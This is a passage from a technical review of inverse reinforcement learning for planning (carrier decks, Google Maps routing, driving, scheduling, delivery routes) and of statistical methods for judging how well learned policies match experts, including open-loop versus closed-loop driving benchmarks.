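Michini and How conclude that the learned policies are qualitatively and quantitatively similar to the demonstrations. The qualitative claim is well supported with four aircraft, where the learned policies resembled the player's games on all four mission measures. The quantitative claim is harder to assess because they set no threshold for a match in advance. They say that most of the 21 unpublished features also matched closely with four aircraft but less closely with eight.

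Success was easier because the player knew which features the planner would use, and because his two styles differed in refuelling, fuel levels and priority, which all have their own features. An experienced handler might care about things that none of the 24 features measures.

The study also doesn't show that learning a reward is better than writing one. The planner with the hand-picked reward landed the priority aircraft first almost every time, as the safe policy did. Michini and How didn't try to tune that reward to imitate either style, so we don't know how close an engineer could have come by adjusting it for a few hours. They also didn't include a policy that copied the player's actions directly.

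Finally, no carrier operator judged the schedules, so the study didn't test whether familiar plans earn more trust.

The study establishes, more modestly, that ten games in each style were enough to produce two planners that differed in much the same way as the player's styles did, without anyone setting the weights by hand. The risky planner's crashes also show that the choice of demonstrator can matter a great deal, and that tests in normal conditions may barely reveal the effect.

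### Michini's later work

Michini and How planned to connect their planner to Ryan and colleagues' more detailed deck simulator, which includes crew movements and deck traffic. But the comparison with naval experts' rules that the MIT team published in 2013 tested the integer program rather than a planner that had learned its reward. Michini's research moved towards making IRL work on larger problems.

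Repeated planning takes a lot of computation. He also notes in his thesis that a single reward that explains a long, complicated demonstration needs many weights, which makes the search larger. In *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, he and How first made an existing method faster by concentrating on states similar to those in the demonstration.

*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) then replaced the single reward with subgoals, which are states that the demonstrator was trying to reach. The method divides a demonstration into parts and explains each part by one subgoal. Only states in the demonstration can be subgoals, so the software solves one planning problem for each of them in advance, and can solve these problems in parallel. It then repeatedly reassigns the recorded actions among the subgoals, with a preference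 for few subgoals.

Michini tested the new method on a 20-by-20 grid where the demonstrator visited several places and returned to the start. It found all four subgoals. Three standard methods, including Abbeel and Ng's, never converged to a good answer, because no simple reward explains why the demonstrator would leave a place and then return to it.

In a simpler example, which Michini chose so that the total times would be similar, the new method was slightly slower, taking 17.4 seconds compared with 16.9 for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

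*Scalable reward learning from demonstration* (Michini, How and Cutler, 2013) removed the need to compute the value function or divide a continuous problem into separate states. One way to do this, which the thesis explains, is to compare the demonstrator's action with that of a simple controller that heads straight for a proposed subgoal. The closer the two actions are, the more likely the demonstrator was heading for that subgoal.

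In one test, a person carried a switched-off quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, around a four-cornered path. The software identified the corners as subgoals, and a real quadrotor flew the path. The whole process took about ten seconds on one computer, though a grid for even a two-dimensional model of the quadrotor would have needed more than ten billion states.

Michini developed a related method for problems without a ready-made controller and tested it on a remote-controlled car. From 30 seconds of driving, the method found six manoeuvres, including turns in which the car skidded sideways.

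The result still depended on the confidence parameter, which sets how competent the driver is assumed to be. In a drive with three different right turns, the software found one subgoal when the parameter was below 10, about three when it was between 10 and 60, and more above that. At high settings, it treated the driver's mistakes as deliberate. Michini, Walsh and colleagues (2015) later published this line of work as a journal article.

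None of the experiments in Michini's thesis used the carrier deck. The deck would suit the subgoal method in one way, because each aircraft starts parked, flies a mission and parks again. But several aircraft pursue different subgoals at the same time. An operational planner also needs a measure of how much delay is acceptable to avoid a crash, and a list of places to reach doesn't include one. The planner may also need to learn from several handlers who do the same job differently, which the thesis leaves for future work.

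## Learned against hand-tuned rewards in routing, driving and scheduling

Michini and How's hand-picked reward was a weak baseline, but other researchers have compared learned rewards with ones that experts tuned carefully. The largest such study used Google Maps.

### Routes on Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) treats the world's roads as a Markov decision process with 200 million states. Each state is a road segment, and each action is a turn from one segment to the next. The features include predicted travel time, distance, road type, surface and speed limit. The demonstrations are 110 million trips that people made with the app's navigation running, with another 10 million held back for testing.

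The learned reward was compared with two hand-made ones. The simpler one counts only predicted travel time. The other adds hand-tuned penalties for things drivers tend to dislike, such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The main measure was how often the highest-scoring route matched the driver's route exactly, which is strict because a single different side street counts as a miss.

On car trips worldwide, the fastest route matched the driver's route 38.9% of the time, the hand-tuned reward's route 42.8% and the learned reward's route 49.6%. This is a relative improvement of about 16% over hand tuning. The average overlap between the recommended route and the driver's rose from 69.1% to 72.1%.

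*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) also reports a 24% global improvement for mopeds and other two-wheelers. But the team had no worldwide data for these vehicles, and the final paper's figure comes from nine cities.

### Ten turns of uncertainty

Maximum entropy IRL copes better with inconsistent drivers than maximum margin planning does, but it is slower. The Google team's algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, considers all the options for the first H turns and assumes that the driver takes the best route after that. For each recorded trip, it does the following:

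1. Find the reward of the best route to the destination from every segment s, and call it v₀(s).
2. For h = 1 up to H, calculate Qₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + vₕ₋₁(s′) and then vₕ(s) = log Σₐ exp(Qₕ(s, a)), where r(s, a) is the reward for turn a and s′ is the segment it leads to.
3. For the first H turns, predict each turn with probability proportional to the exponential of its final Q. After that, follow the best route.
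4. Adjust the reward to bring the predicted route closer to the one the driver took.

For example, if two turns have final Q values of −10 and −11, the model predicts that drivers take the first about 73% of the time. Beyond the horizon, it predicts that they always take the better turn.

An H of 0 gives a form of maximum margin planning, an H of 1 gives Bayesian IRL, and an infinite H gives maximum entropy IRL. The team got the most matches with H = 10, which also made training 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. With the largest reward function, the new algorithm matched 50.3% of car trips in the nine cities, only slightly more than the 50.1% matched by maximum entropy IRL.

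### Where the improvement came from

Training the worldwide model took 1.4 years of GPU time, so the team compared most designs in the nine cities, which included Cairo, Manila and Nottingham. The table shows the share of trips that each reward matched exactly.

| Reward | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Weighted sum, maximum margin | 42.4% | 46.9% |
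| Weighted sum, receding horizon | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network, receding horizon | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Separate value for each link, receding horizon | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network and link values, receding horizon | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Learning better weights for a weighted sum raised the match rate for cars by 2.8 percentage points, and more flexible rewards added another 4.8. Most of the second gain came from giving each link in the road network its own value, which takes 360 million parameters worldwide. According to Barnes and colleagues, these values tend to highlight map errors, such as a road in Nottingham that Google had wrongly marked as private because of a gate. Some of the improvement therefore comes from correcting for map errors rather than learning what drivers want. The values learned for existing links also provide no information about new roads.

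Even the 2.8 points may partly reflect local habits rather than better general priorities, because the learned models had separate weights for each region. A model trained in Barcelona was about 9% less accurate at predicting routes in Syracuse than the model trained in Syracuse.

Learning didn't always help. The team started all the learned models from the hand-tuned baseline, yet the weighted sum they trained with maximum margin planning ended up slightly worse than the baseline on car trips. Because of that head start, the study shows that data could improve on the engineers' work, but not whether learning could have replaced it. Hand tuning also fell short for two-wheelers, where the penalties matched slightly fewer trips than simply choosing the fastest route.

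People using navigation presumably follow many of its suggestions, so the recorded trips may favour whatever reward Google was already using. The trips also all came from the same two weeks, so the test doesn't cover a change of season or a major road closure.

The researchers didn't test behavioural cloning, so we don't know whether it would have matched more trips. There are still good practical reasons to learn a reward. They argue that a cloned policy would need a recommended turn for every combination of location and destination, while a single reward works for every destination. Google can also calculate the reward for each link in advance, store it, and answer requests with an ordinary route search.

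Barnes mentions improvements in live A/B experiments, where some users get the new version and others the old one, but gives no figures for these experiments. The 2024 paper adds that the team applied the policy at large scale in Google Maps. Neither reports whether travellers were happier with their routes.

### Tuning a car's driving style

A self-driving car must also decide how fast to take a bend and how close to drive to the kerb. In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) studied a planner at Volkswagen that generates about 4,000 possible manoeuvres in each planning cycle. The planner scores each manoeuvre with a weighted sum of 12 features and selects a high-scoring one that meets fixed constraints. Seven features describe the car's motion, such as its acceleration. Others include its distance from the kerb and the centre of the lane.

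The usual calculations for maximum entropy IRL would be impossible here, so the researchers used the planner's candidate paths instead. They recorded a person driving, found the candidates closest to the person's path, and adjusted the reward weights to make those candidates more probable relative to the rest.

An expert had tuned one reward for general driving. Learning started from the expert's weights and produced one reward for straight roads and another for curves. On separate test roads, the learned rewards reduced the average distance between the planner's path and the human driver's by 22% on straights and 4% on curves, compared with the expert's reward. Starting from random weights gave reductions of 73% and 43%, but these are relative to the random weights, so they are much less impressive than they sound.

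The comparison gives learning two advantages. The expert had to write a single reward to cover every road, while the software could specialise. The software also learned to stay close to the human's path, and the comparison measured success by that closeness, whereas an expert might reasonably prefer a smoother ride than the human gave. The researchers also recorded only static surroundings and switched off the recognition of other road users, so the results don't show how a learned reward would handle traffic.

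### Learning which task comes next

Scheduling has more in common with the carrier deck. Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, argue that IRL is impractical for scheduling because hundreds of tasks produce too many states and IRL needs a model of how each action changes the situation. Their method is a form of behavioural cloning that learns which task an expert would schedule next, without learning a reward function.

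Suppose a handler could launch aircraft A, B or C and launches A. This one decision provides four training examples: A over B and A over C are correct, while B over A and C over A are incorrect. Each example contains the differences between the two tasks' features, such as their deadlines, together with facts about the overall situation, such as the share of workers who are idle. A classifier, f, learns to output 1 if the expert would choose task i over task j and 0 otherwise. The software then picks the task that wins the most comparisons:

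next task = the i that maximises Σⱼ f(i, j)

A second classifier decides whether to start that task now or wait. Because f compares only two tasks at a time, an engineer can train it on small problems and use it on larger ones.

The first test of the method used artificial problems with 20 tasks and two workers, with a program that followed known rules as the expert. The method averaged at least 90% accuracy, both when the expert scheduled a task and when the expert waited. It needed five perfect schedules to reach this accuracy, or 15 if the expert made mistakes 20% of the time.

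They also used a naval training game in which players launch decoys to divert incoming missiles. The players ranged from people with general knowledge of the problem to experts with professional experience. The researchers chose 16 scenarios in which at least one player had protected the ship from every missile. To test the software on each scenario, they trained it on successful games from the other 15. The software averaged 87,540 points, compared with 74,728 for the players, and beat the players' average in 12 of the 16 scenarios.

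If the software were no better than the players, it would win at least 12 of 16 about 3.8% of the time. Gombolay and colleagues give 1.1%, which is the chance of winning at least 13. The comparison is also with the average player, but the software learned only from successful games, so it could beat the average without being better than the players it learned from.

### Giving the optimiser a head start

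Gombolay and colleagues then passed the learned schedule to an optimiser with a hand-written objective and constraints. The optimiser uses branch and bound, which divides the possible schedules into groups and discards groups that can't contain the best one. For example, if the learned schedule scores 100 (lower is better) and every schedule that begins with a certain decoy must score at least 105, the optimiser can ignore all of those.

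With this head start, the optimiser found the best schedule 6.7 times as fast on average. On scenarios with 20 missiles, the optimiser combined with software trained on a 10-missile scenario was 9.5 times as fast as the optimiser alone.

In this design, the demonstrations affect how long the search takes but not which schedules count as good. On a carrier, officers could keep control of the objective, and bad demonstrations would mostly waste computing time. But if the operator stops the search early, which could happen often on a deck that needs a new plan within seconds, the plan might be close to the one the software learned from people, including any bad habits.

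Gombolay and colleagues describe 2011 software by Banerjee and colleagues that combined learning and optimisation for carrier deck scheduling. The software learned from previously solved problems to predict limits on how good a schedule could be. It needed no human demonstrations, but someone had to solve many scheduling problems first.

### Copying delivery drivers

Amazon's delivery drivers often depart from their planned routes. In 2021, Amazon and MIT released thousands of real routes and challenged researchers to predict the order in which experienced drivers would make their stops. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues, 2023) suggests that drivers consider things a standard route planner leaves out, such as good parking spots and narrow streets.

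Researchers entered several IRL methods, which did poorly. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues blame the size of the problem. The state has to record which stops the driver has already made, and 100 stops allow about 10³⁰ combinations.

The best entries combined patterns in the data with conventional route planning. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021) describes the winning method, which looks up similar past routes, extracts rules about which stops belong together and which come first, and then searches for a good route that obeys these rules. The teams in second and third place studied the drivers' routes and noticed patterns in how drivers moved between zones of a city. They tuned multipliers that increased the travel times of unusual moves, then used an ordinary route solver to plan the routes.

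*Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes software that learned the order in which drivers visit zones and used a conventional solver to order the stops within each zone. It scored 0.0374, where lower is better, comparable to the top three.

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues later did better with inverse optimisation, which infers the costs that a person seems to be minimising. They assume that the driver chooses the route x with the lowest value of

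θ·x + h(x)

Here x records whether the route uses each possible leg, θ contains the learned cost of each leg, and h adds penalties that the researchers designed. To learn from a recorded route, the software does the following:

1. Temporarily add 1 to the cost of every leg the driver used, and subtract 1 from the cost of every other leg.
2. Find the cheapest route at these adjusted costs.
3. If it is the driver's route, leave θ alone. Otherwise, lower the learned cost of the legs that only the driver used, and raise the cost of the legs that only the solver used.

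As in maximum margin planning, the driver's route must score better than every other route by a margin that grows with how much the two routes differ. The software can use the same solver for learning and planning, which makes the method practical for large problems.

The method scored 0.0302, which would have placed second among the 48 finalists. However, the researchers developed it after the contest, when they could read about the other entries, and their penalties resemble those of the second- and third-place teams.

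More fundamentally, *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) points out that the contest left out the total cost of a route, one of the delivery industry's main concerns. A method could therefore do well by copying a detour that wastes time and fuel.

### When each approach did better

When experts had already tuned a reward, learning new weights for the same kind of formula brought modest gains, such as 2.8 percentage points for cars in Google's nine cities and 4% on Volkswagen's curves. The larger gain at Google came from details that nobody could set by hand, and it required 110 million recorded trips, which is more missions than a carrier will ever record.

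Hand-written rules did well in the Amazon challenge. Drivers' habits were regular enough for researchers to spot, and the problem was too large for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). When people can write down the goal and constraints, as in missile defence, an optimiser can improve on the experts, and demonstrations mainly help it finish sooner.

Except for the missile game, these comparisons scored methods by how closely they matched recorded behaviour, which favours learned rewards. In a contest scored like Amazon's, Ryan and colleagues' optimiser would have lost points for departing from the experts' landing order, even when doing so saved time.

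### Dividing the work between people and data

Most of these systems are mixtures of hand-written and learned parts:

| System | What people chose | What the data determined |
|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | Features and initial penalties | Regional weights and link values |
| Volkswagen's planner | Features, constraints and discount factor | Feature weights |
| Missile defence | Features, constraints and objective | The optimiser's starting schedule |
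| Delivery routes, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues | Constraints and extra penalties | Costs of travel between zones |

A similar division could work on the carrier deck. Crashes are too rare to estimate their weight from a small log, so officers could set it themselves, at 20,000 minutes for example. Ryan and colleagues' optimiser had no penalty for changing the landing order, but officers could estimate one from the records, because handlers face that decision on most missions. If handlers usually leave the order alone when a change would save two minutes, but usually change it to save four, the penalty is probably around three minutes.

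However, fixing one weight can distort the others. Suppose a handler acts as if a crash equals 800 minutes and declines a change to the landing order that would cut the crash risk by 0.01 percentage points. To the handler, the safety benefit is worth 0.08 minutes. With the officers' weight it is worth two minutes, so the software will infer that the handler treats changing the order as equivalent to at least two minutes, when the true figure could be a few seconds.

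The planner would then be too reluctant to reorder landings, even when reordering would make them safer. It is better to estimate both weights from the records, and to replace the handlers' crash weight with the officers' only when the planner starts planning.

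## Measuring how closely the learned policy follows the experts

There are several ways to measure how closely a planner matches the experts' recorded behaviour, and they can rank the same two planners differently.

### The measures

Every measure needs held-out records, which are records not used for training. It is best to hold out whole missions, because neighbouring moments in a mission are nearly identical, and a policy trained on some of them could score well on the others by memorizing.

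In the table, aᵢ is the expert's action in the i-th recorded situation sᵢ, π(sᵢ) is the policy's choice there, and pᵢ is the probability the policy gives to the expert's action. The feature expectations µ are defined as before, and d(s) is the share of time the expert (E) or the policy (π) spends in state s.

| Measure | Formula | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | share of decisions with π(sᵢ) = aᵢ | Different choices in the same situation | How much each difference matters |
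| Log-likelihood | (1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ | Overconfident predictions | How much each difference matters |
| Whole-plan match | identical plans / all plans | Any departure from the expert's plan | Whether the departure is trivial |
| Overlap | shared part / expert's whole plan | The size of a departure | Whether it comes at a critical point |
| Feature distance | ‖µ_E − µ(π)‖ | Different average totals | Extremes that cancel out |
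| State distance | 1 − Σₛ min(d_E(s), d_π(s)) | Time spent in different situations | The order of events |
| Outcome difference | policy's average − experts' average | Changes in time, fuel or accidents | Whether operators would recognise the plan |

Agreement is the easiest of these measures to explain to operators, but a high agreement rate may mean little. If drivers stay in their lane in 95% of the records, a policy that never changes lanes agrees with them 95% of the time.

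Log-likelihood is more informative than the agreement rate when experts vary. For the handler who refuels in nine records out of ten, a policy that always refuels agrees with 90% of the decisions. A policy that refuels with probability 0.9 agrees with only 82% of them on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), yet it describes the handler better. Its average log-likelihood per decision is −0.33, compared with −0.47 for a policy that refuels with probability 0.99. The policy that always refuels scores minus infinity, because it assigns zero probability to the decisions in which the handler did not refuel.

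When whole plans are compared, the agreement score depends on what is counted. Suppose a planner moves one of twenty returning aircraft from first place in the landing order to last and leaves the others in sequence. Every aircraft now has a different place, so a place-by-place comparison gives 0% agreement. But only 19 of the 190 pairs of aircraft land in a different order, so a comparison by pairs gives 90%. If the aircraft that moved is leaking fuel, 90% is far too high, because the comparison counts every pair equally.

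Feature distance doesn't reflect differences that the features leave out. If the only fuel feature is the average level, it can't distinguish an expert who keeps every tank half full from a policy that keeps half the tanks full and the rest empty. The state distance between them is 1, the maximum. But on a deck with billions of states, hardly any state occurs twice, so engineers have to compare the distributions of a few summary quantities rather than of full states.

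Agarwal, Andrews and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Evaluation of Excavator Operators using Learned Reward Functions*, do this for people learning to drive an excavator in a simulator. Their software learns how experts' engine torque, power and fuel consumption vary over time, and separately learns from counts of collisions and knocked-over obstacles. It scores a newcomer by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the experts. For distributions p and q this is

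Σₛ p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s))

and it is zero only if they are the same. The researchers left out the path of the excavator's arm on purpose, so a newcomer can find a different way to do the job without losing points.

Rosbach and colleagues also compared the total reward of the learned and demonstrated driving. This comparison hides any change in a feature whose weight is close to zero. If the learned weights are wrong, the difference in reward can be small even when the driving is quite unlike the human's.

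### One bad decision in a thousand

A policy that agrees with the expert on 99% of decisions matches an entire 100-decision plan only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming the disagreements are independent. Matching half the plans would take 99.3% agreement per decision. If the disagreements cluster in a few missions, more of the other plans match in full. This compounding is partly why routes chosen using Google's learned reward matched under half of car trips exactly, although the routes overlapped by 72% on average.

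Averages also give every disagreement the same weight. Suppose planner A disagrees with the handler on ten decisions in 1,000, all about parking spots, and each loses a tenth of a minute. Planner B disagrees only once in 1,000 decisions, but it leaves a leaking aircraft in the queue and adds five percentage points to the risk of a crash. If a crash is equivalent to losing 20,000 minutes, A's mistakes lose one minute in total and B's mistake is equivalent to losing 1,000. Yet B has the higher agreement rate, at 99.9% compared with 99.0% for A.

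Real driving data shows a milder version of this. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) tested models that predict from dashboard-camera video whether the driver will accelerate, brake, turn left or turn right. Overall, the weakest model was right 78% of the time and the best 83%. Both were right about 90% of the time on straight roads, but in turns the weakest was right 32% of the time and the best 51%.

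An engineer could weight each disagreement by how serious its consequences are, but would then have to choose exchange rates again. It is simpler to report results for ordinary decisions and each kind of emergency separately, and to stage enough emergencies to draw conclusions about them.

### How often experts agree with each other

If two experienced handlers agree on only 85% of decisions, nobody should expect a planner to agree with either of them 95% of the time. The rate of agreement between experts is a better benchmark than 100%. To measure it, an engineer can show the same situations to several handlers separately and compare their answers. Repeating some cases a few weeks later shows how often each handler gives the same answer again.

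Some agreement happens by chance. If two handlers each refuel 90% of the time and decide independently, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two handlers actually agree on 91% of cases, κ = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

A planner can also agree with experts more often than they agree with each other without making better decisions than they do. Suppose each case has two options, and every handler independently picks the more popular one 80% of the time. Two handlers then agree 68% of the time, while a planner that has learned to always pick the more popular option agrees with each of them 80% of the time, whether or not the majority view is wise.

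Cases that divide the experts need different treatment from cases where they agree. When all five handlers agree and the planner differs, someone should find out why. When they split three to two, we learn little about the planner from a disagreement, because either answer is defensible.

The driving test in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) ignores a planner's rule violation if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene, for example by briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. This avoids penalising sensible behaviour, but it also excuses the planner whenever the human's violation was a mistake.

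### How many cases are enough

Suppose a planner agrees with a handler on 18 of 20 test cases. For an observed share p in n cases, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If the planner agrees with the experts in 18 out of 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its agreement rate is about 70% to 97%, so it could be as good as another handler or much worse. With 180 out of 200, the interval shrinks to between 85% and 93%. An engineer needs about 385 cases to estimate a rate near 90% to within three percentage points.

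Accidents are harder because they are rare. If the true accident rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without an accident | Accident rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a policy completes n runs without a crash, the 95% upper confidence limit on its crash risk is about 3/n, provided n is more than about 30. Michini and How simulated 100 missions for each policy, so even a record with no crashes would have given a limit of about 3%, too high to distinguish the two crash risks in the refuelling example, 0.1% and 1%. Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of missions, but it can reveal only the kinds of accident that the simulator includes.

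These formulas assume independent cases, but decisions within one mission are rarely independent. With m decisions per mission and a correlation of ρ between them, a sample of n decisions is equivalent to only about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Twenty missions of 50 decisions each provide 1,000 decisions, but with ρ = 0.1 they are equivalent to about 170 independent ones.

Results also vary between runs of the same policy, so a small improvement may be luck. *MOVER* (2026) describes a driving planner that beat two alternatives in all three paired runs, by one to five extra successful routes out of 220. If two planners were equally good, one of them would still win all three runs a quarter of the time (2 × ½³), so the paper calls the gain consistent but "not statistically resolved". One of two equally good planners would win six runs out of six only about 3% of the time. On the deck,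 giving both policies the same sequence of random breakdowns helps, so that neither has an easier set of missions.

A test that finds no significant difference between a planner and the experts doesn't show that they are equivalent, because the test may be too small to detect one. To show equivalence, an engineer has to state how large a difference would matter and show that the real one is probably smaller. If handlers agree with each other 85% of the time and a shortfall of five points is acceptable, the planner's whole confidence interval should lie above 80%. Agreement in 180 of 200 cases meets this standard, but agreement in 18 of 20 doesn't, because the smaller sample gives a wider interval that extends below 80%.

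### Replaying the log or letting the policy act

Evaluators usually measure agreement and likelihood in an open-loop test. The policy chooses an action for a recorded situation, and the test then moves to the next recorded situation regardless of that choice. In a closed-loop test, run in a simulator or in reality, the policy's actions affect the situations it faces next.

The best evidence on whether a policy's errors on recorded data predict its performance in use comes from driving. Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 models to steer a car in the CARLA simulator and compared their errors on recorded drives with their success at reaching destinations. The correlations below are for the better half of the models on each error measure, in a town that none of the models had seen. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

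| Measure of steering error | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Squared error, forward camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error, forward camera, with disturbances added to the driving | 0.54 |
| Squared error, three cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error, forward camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong direction (left, straight or right), forward camera | 0.65 |

Two models had similar average error, but one completed most trips while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A brief mistake of this kind barely changes the average. Weighting errors by the car's speed to emphasise dangerous mistakes did not improve the correlation between error and driving performance.

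The extra cameras helped because they point 30 degrees to either side, so their images resemble the view from a car that has drifted off course. An engineer could improve an open-loop test on the carrier deck in the same way, by creating situations that good handlers avoid, such as an aircraft parked in the way of a catapult, and asking handlers what they would do next.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic, and found that a planner that scored better than another on one kind of test could even score worse on the other kind. All scores run from 0 to 100, and the last two columns show closed-loop scores.

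| Planner | Open-loop | Traffic follows the recording | Traffic reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, a simple rule-based planner | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Open, learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed, rule-based | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

IDM follows the middle of a lane and keeps its distance from the car in front. In one scene it stayed safely on the road but got a low open-loop score because it took a different lane from the human. PDM-Open, which receives no information about other vehicles, took the human's lane but gradually drifted off the road.

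PDM-Closed and PDM-Hybrid each output a path for the next eight seconds, but the simulated car follows only the first two seconds before the planner produces another. PDM-Hybrid adds a learned correction to the later part of the path, which doubles PDM-Closed's open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drives.

Closed-loop scores have weaknesses as well. PDM-Closed chooses among 15 candidate paths with a formula that closely resembles the test's, so it is partly optimising for the test. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that IDM may also have an unfair advantage, because the reacting cars in the simulator follow a similar model. In the bottom row of the table, the score for the human's recorded drive drops to 80 when traffic reacts, presumably because the simulated cars no longer do what the real ones did and a replay can't adjust. An engineer should therefore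 run the experts' recorded decisions through a simulator before using it to judge anyone else's.

### Newer driving tests

Later studies have mostly confirmed that ordinary prediction error is a poor guide. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 models on longer and harder routes than Codevilla and colleagues had used. The two error measures that seemed most promising in 2018 correlated at only 0.22 and 0.56 with a score that combines distance completed and traffic violations.

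Aich and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.69 by giving more weight to errors in situations where the model was unsure. They measured uncertainty by running the model several times with random parts of the network switched off and checking how much its predictions varied. The method looks promising but is not yet dependable, because in one of their tests with a small remote-controlled car, the unweighted error in steering and speed predicted the driving score better.

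Even a single model can perform much worse in a closed-loop test than in an open-loop one. *Post-Training and Test-Time Scaling of Generative Agent Behavior Models* (2025) reports a model that made 100% of the expected progress at intersections in an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, it made 76% when going straight and 45% when turning right, because small drifts accumulated. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) studied software that predicts how other road users will move. More accurate predictions didn't always lead to better driving, and some models with up to 86% fewer parameters led to driving that was as good as with the full-sized models, or better.

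One response is to keep the recorded situations but stop scoring similarity to the human. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, takes a planner's path for the next four seconds and calculates

collisions × road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

The first two terms are 1 if the car causes no collision and stays within the drivable area. Otherwise, they can reduce the whole score to zero. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, still classes the original version as open-loop, because the planner plans only once and the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the planned car does.

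In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared NAVSIM with Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes. For eight published planners, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90. For a separate set of seven, the correlation between distance from the human's path and closed-loop driving performance was −0.36. We'd expect a negative correlation if planners that strayed further from the human's path drove worse, but one this size could easily arise by chance with seven planners.

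The correlation of 0.90 is encouraging but imprecise, since with eight planners the 95% interval is roughly 0.5 to 0.98. The planners also differ in sensors and training data, and the same planner's Bench2Drive score can change by about five points between runs. Aich and colleagues found a correlation below 0.69 for the NAVSIM score among their own models.

The main exception in Wang and colleagues' data was SafeDrive, a very cautious planner. It had the best collision score of the eight and came third on NAVSIM, but fifth on Bench2Drive, which penalises slow driving. Wang and colleagues suggest that small delays add up. A car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses about 2% on NAVSIM, but on a whole route it may miss a green light, wait for the next one and eventually run out of time. They did not test this explanation directly. On a carrier deck, a planner that waits a little too long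 before each launch could likewise look fine on each decision while the aircraft overhead run low on fuel.

Cao and colleagues try to capture such effects without a full simulation. Their method first scores the planner's four-second path from a recorded scene. It then scores new plans from artificial scenes, prepared in advance, in which the car is up to two metres to either side of the human's position, or further ahead or behind. Scenes closer to the end of the planner's first path count more, with a weight proportional to exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is the distance from that point and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Among 83 planners, the combined score explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best single-stage test.

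Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, asked people what good driving would be in unusual situations. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe 4,021 recorded segments of 20 seconds each, chosen from events that make up less than 0.03% of driving. For the validation and test segments, trained raters scored three possible paths from 0 to 10. They started at 10 and took off two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. A planner whose path stays within a set distance of a rated path gets that path's score. Beyond this distance, the score becomes

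rater's score × 0.1^(x − 1)

where x is the planner's distance from the rated path divided by the distance allowed. At 1.2 times the allowed distance, a path rated 10 is worth 6.3. The planner gets the best result from the three paths, and never less than 4.

This measure improves on distance from a single human's path because it accepts more than one good answer. The two measures also rank planners differently. In Waymo's public contest, one entry had among the smallest distance errors but scored poorly against the raters' paths, while another had a larger error but one of the best scores. Because the score has a floor of 4, a dangerous path can get the same score as a sensible path that no rater considered. The test is also open-loop, so it doesn't show whether the planner can recover from its own mistakes.

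Some evidence supports open-loop tests. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), also from Waymo, reports that within one family of models, more training computation steadily reduced both open-loop error and closed-loop failures. An engineer can therefore probably use open-loop tests to discard the weaker versions of a planner. Relying on them to compare a learned planner with a hand-written one is riskier, so a closed-loop test should decide that comparison. This is practical for the carrier deck because Michini and How's planner already includes a simulator.

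### Estimating results from other people's decisions

Medicine rarely has a trusted simulator, and trying an unproven policy on patients could harm them. Off-policy evaluation instead uses a log of other people's decisions to estimate how well a new policy would do. It gives more weight to the cases in which those people did what the policy would have done.

If b(a | s) is the probability that the people in the log choose action a in situation s, the estimate for n patients is

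V = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ, where wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

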